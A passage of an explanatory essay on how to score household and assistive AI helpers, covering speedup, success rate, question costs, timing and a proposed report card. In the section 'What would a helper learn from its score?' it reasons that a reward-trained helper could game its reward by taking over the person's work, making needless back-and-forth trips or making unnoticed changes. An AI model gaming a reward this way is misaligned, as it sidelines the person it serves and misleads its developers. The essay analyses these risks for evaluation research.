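The correlation is 0.97 when the spread is 0.4 but only 0.45 when the spread is 0.05, although people judge the same way in both cases. Developers often have to choose between helpers that are this close. In the MindZero trial, for example, the two best had speedups of 0.197 and 0.234.

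The instructions may also have made the ratings and scores agree more closely. Puig and colleagues told participants to finish as fast as possible, so a helper that saved time was helpful by definition. Participants rated helpfulness on a scale from "hurting" through "neutral" to "very helpful", but they were not asked how tiring the chore was or whether the helper had done anything they disliked. The ratings therefore support speedup only as a measure of help for someone in a hurry.

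### A slower chore that went better

Success and speed gave opposite results when *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that gives instructions through an augmented-reality headset. The assistant has no body, so it can't fetch anything. Twelve people made tea, sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. The table shows how they did on their first attempt at a task.

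| Guidance | Success rate | Steps with errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 39% | 106 s |
| Paper instructions | 29% | 18% | 144 s |
| AI assistant | 70% | 16% | 187 s |

People were slower with the assistant (a speedup of −0.43) but more than three times as likely to succeed. Although each success rate comes from few attempts, a gap of 50 points is hard to dismiss. The clock stopped when participants said they had finished, whether or not they had done the task correctly, so the 106 seconds without the assistant mostly measure how long people took to apply the tourniquet incorrectly. That faster time is no reason to prefer working without the assistant. Participants still rated their satisfaction with it only 3.0 out of 5.

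People may also have learned from the assistant. Those who used it first and then worked without guidance succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had started with paper instructions. Repeating the task explains part of the improvement in both groups. The usual household scores don't measure what a person can do after the helper is gone.

A rising score can also hide a growing burden on the people in the team. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026), an AI agent analyzed archaeological data with two simulated colleagues. Shared notes and required approvals raised the team's performance from 0.63 to 0.76, while messages rose from 6.1 to 18 per session and the simulated people's other actions rose from 1.6 to 2.2. The agent scored 0.71 working alone, so the improved team outperformed it by only 0.05, about one standard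 error.

### What would a helper learn from its score?

A measure has more influence when developers train a helper on it, because the helper changes its behavior to raise its score. Watch-And-Help's training reward gives Bob 2 points per goal predicate, minus 0.1 per step, and counts predicates met by either Bob or Alice. This sensibly avoids rewarding Bob for competing with Alice for plates, but it also means the reward doesn't depend on which of them does the work.

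For the table for two, the six objects are worth 12 points. Here are three ways the chore could go:

| What happens | Finished at step | Alice's actions | Bob's training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share the work | 80 | 80 | 4.0 |
| Bob knows where everything is and does it all, while Alice waits for him to move out of her way | 78 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Bob takes the short trips and leaves Alice the long ones | 78 | 78 | 4.2 |

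Two steps are enough to make taking over more rewarding than sharing. The last two rows have the same reward, even though Alice does nothing in one and works throughout in the other. The order of training might strengthen Bob's tendency to take over, because he practiced the whole chore alone before working beside the simulated Alice.

Bob might also earn reward for pointless work. If he received 2 points every time a predicate became true, he could carry a plate to a counter five meters away and bring it back in 14 steps, for a net gain of 0.6 points. Any such loop shorter than 20 steps would increase his total reward. The code may credit each predicate only once, which would prevent this.

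All of this is reasoning from the formula. Puig and colleagues report neither behavior, and the helper they trained this way, with a planner to carry out its choices, gave effective help. The same kind of reasoning suggests what other scores would encourage:

| Score used for training | What it would encourage | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Finishing by step 250 | Finishing at step 249 when step 80 was possible |
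| Average speedup | Large proportional savings | Concentrating on short chores, where a few steps count for more |
| Cumulative reward | Finishing, then saving steps | Taking over whenever that is quicker |
| Task offloading | Doing a large share of the chore | Keeping the person from doing her part |
| Low undo rate | Changes that the person leaves alone | Changes that she doesn't notice |

The AssistanceZero paper gives a similar warning about the offloading row. The other rows are predictions that someone could test by training otherwise identical helpers on different scores and comparing what they do.

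### What does a question cost?

One response is to combine several measures into a single formula. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, do this for a robot that assists the same simulated household over several days and can ask questions before it acts. Each day has 12 steps of one hour. Their "clarification utility" divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step:

`U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step) = C / (T + K)`

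C is the number of steps in which the robot gave the right help, T is the total number of steps, and K is the number of questions. Each question therefore counts as an extra hour in which the robot failed to help.

The robots in this example are invented because He and colleagues publish their results as charts. The last two columns convert the results into Alice's time, assuming correct help saves her 40 steps and wrong help saves none.

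| Robot | Questions in a day | Correct hours | Utility | Net saving if an answer takes 3 steps | Net saving if it takes 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 6 of 12 | 0.50 | 240 | 240 |
| Asks when very unsure | 4 | 9 of 12 | 0.56 | 348 | 240 |
| Asks every hour | 12 | 12 of 12 | 0.50 | 444 | 120 |

A robot that is always right after one short question scores no higher on utility than one that is wrong half the time. The robot that asks every hour saves Alice the most time if answering is quick, but the least if each question wakes her from a nap. Its utility is the same in both cases because the penalty per question is fixed in advance.

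That price isn't even constant. One more question raises the utility only if it adds more than U correct steps:

`(C + g) / (T + K + 1) > C / (T + K)   when   g > U`

Here g is the expected gain in correct steps. A question has to be worth half an hour of correct help at a utility of 0.5, and three-quarters of an hour at 0.75. If an answer always leads to the right help, a robot at 0.75 should ask only when it is less than 25% sure of being right. As the robot improves, a question must bring a larger gain to be worth asking, even though the value of Alice's time hasn't changed.

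The robot that He and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning works to a different price. It earns 1 point for acting correctly without asking and −1 for acting wrongly. A question earns 1 − c if it was needed and −c if it wasn't, where c is the cost of asking. If p is the chance that the robot would be right without asking, it should ask when:

`p < (2 − c) / 3`

With a penalty of 0.2, a robot should ask whenever it is less than 60% sure. A robot trained to ask at that threshold would lose utility by asking once its utility was above 0.4. The paper doesn't give the penalty it used.

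He and colleagues acknowledge that their utility measure penalizes every question equally, whether it concerns the person's overall intention or a particular object. They also plot accuracy against the frequency of questions, which is more informative. One method had high utility on several later days but lower average accuracy than the best methods, and the utility alone would not have shown this. Cumulative reward is also a composite, so it can hide the same kind of difference.

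### Scoring the moment as well as the result

In an October 2026 study of proactive assistants, Yang and colleagues kept two scores apart. They tested 60 situations with a small robot called Reachy Mini, divided equally among guidance, warnings and responses to people's needs. Nobody told the robot when to act. The scores were:

`timing error = |time the robot acted − time help was needed|`

`outcome = required events completed / all required events`

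The outcome score falls to zero if the robot does steps out of the required order. In the guidance cases, Claude Fable 5 acted closer to the right moment than GPT-6 Astra, with an average error of 9.3 seconds against 12.6, but its outcome score was lower, at 0.48 against 0.76. A developer who saw only the timing would have preferred the model that did less of what was needed. The researchers' own system, ProAgent, did best on both measures, with an average error of 1.3 seconds and an outcome score of 0.91.

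Both formulas contain debatable choices. A warning five seconds before a pot boils over has the same timing error as one five seconds after, though only the first can prevent the spill. A robot that completes four of five events in the wrong order gets the same outcome score as one that does nothing.

Yang and colleagues also tested systems on recorded video, using a composite of correctness and promptness called PAUC. Silence scores 0.25, and wrong answers pull the score towards zero. Under one set of instructions, an earlier system called Dispider scored 0.238, less than if it had stayed silent throughout. When the systems knew what to look out for, GPT-6 gave slightly more complete answers than ProAgent (0.152 against 0.143) but had a much lower PAUC (0.41 against 0.61). GPT-6 took an average of 16.6 seconds to begin responding, compared with 1.1 seconds for ProAgent. The researchers point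 out that even a timely response to a video doesn't establish that anyone benefited.

### Three groups of measures

In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose more broadly that researchers also measure how well people and AI systems work together. They argue that comparing AI systems with people working alone steers developers towards replacing people. They sort the measures into three groups, and the last column shows which household measures fit each group best.

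| Group | What it covers | Household measures |
|---|---|---|
| Team task performance | Quality and novelty of the result, time and resources, stability across conditions | Success rate, speedup, cumulative reward |
| Human-centric outcomes | User experience, learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance, sense of control | Workload, felt control |
| Collaborative fluency | Communication, shared understanding, responsiveness, recovery from mistakes | Messages, idle time, corrections |

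All three of Watch-And-Help's scores belong to the first group. The list is useful for checking what a benchmark omits, but for household robots it has a gap, since none of the groups clearly includes side effects such as drawers left open in a bedroom. The omission is understandable because Kulveit and colleagues mostly have other work in mind and suggest starting with software engineering. Their paper argues for such tests but doesn't report trying out the measures.

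### A report card for a helper

An evaluation of household helpers could report speedup and add measures of what it misses. In an example with invented figures, 20 people each do three matched chores: one alone, one with a steady version of the helper, Bob, and one with a bold version that acts on its first guess. Each chore takes 100 steps when done alone.

| Measure | Alone | Steady Bob | Bold Bob |
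|---|---|---|---|
| Average speedup | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Distribution of speedups | | 5 at +0.33, 10 at +0.25, 5 at +0.18 | 8 at +1.00, 5 at 0, 5 at −0.38, 2 at −0.60 |
| Episodes made slower | | 0% | 35% |
| Success | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Average steps | 100 | 80 | 110 |
| Person's actions | 100 | 76 | 58 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 37 | 35 | 31 |
| Unneeded changes per chore | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
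| Endorsed after seeing a full record | | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The two Bobs have the same average speedup. The distribution shows that bold Bob halves the time of eight chores and lengthens seven, including two that nobody finishes. Cumulative reward would distinguish them, at 0.68 for steady Bob and 0.46 for bold Bob, compared with 0.60 for people alone. But it would still not show that bold Bob spares people far more work.

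Which Bob is better depends on the person. Suppose Alice would wait w steps to avoid one action. Per chore, steady Bob is worth 20 + 24w steps to her and bold Bob is worth −10 + 42w, so she should prefer bold Bob if w is above about 1.7. If every unneeded change also bothers her as much as a 10-step delay, w has to be above about 3.1. A published composite would use the same weights for everyone, but with the separate rows each person can apply her own.

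Kulveit and colleagues likewise suggest choosing and weighting measures to suit the kind of collaboration. That flexibility brings back the risk of picking a flattering result, so researchers should name their main measure before the trial, then publish every row with its uncertainty. In the example, steady Bob's lead of six endorsements could be due to chance. If seven people endorsed only steady Bob's work and one endorsed only bold Bob's, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

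### Who can fill in the card?

Most of the measures on the card take little extra work to collect in a simulated test. Researchers can calculate the distribution of speedups, the share of slower episodes and the success rates from runs they already do. A simulator can also record the person's actions and every change to the home, though someone has to decide which changes were unneeded.

Measuring workload and endorsement requires real people. If each of the 60 chores took ten minutes, each questionnaire two minutes and each review of what Bob had done five minutes, the trial would take about 15 hours of participants' time, or 46 minutes per person. That is too long to repeat for every new version of Bob, but comparable to the MindZero trial, where sessions lasted about an hour.

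Simulated people can't yet provide reliable data for those two rows. Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulations based on language models probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion, bias and the variety of real users. Kotalwar and colleagues likewise see their simulated coworkers as a way to find ideas worth testing with people. The simulated people in PACT are relatively well checked. Their planned activities had a similarity score of 0.81 with those of the real people they were modeled on, compared with 0.55 for a generic simulation. But a program that predicts what someone will do may not predict how she will feel about a robot's repeated questions.

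Even the rows that a simulator can fill in need checking, as the gap between PARTNR's two helpers with real people showed. Kulveit and colleagues propose testing in three tiers: the AI system alone, then with simulated people, and then with real participants close to release. For a household helper, the developer could fill in the simulated rows for all ten versions of Bob, then invite people to try the best two or three. She should not choose those by average speedup alone, because bold Bob could be selected for his eight good chores.
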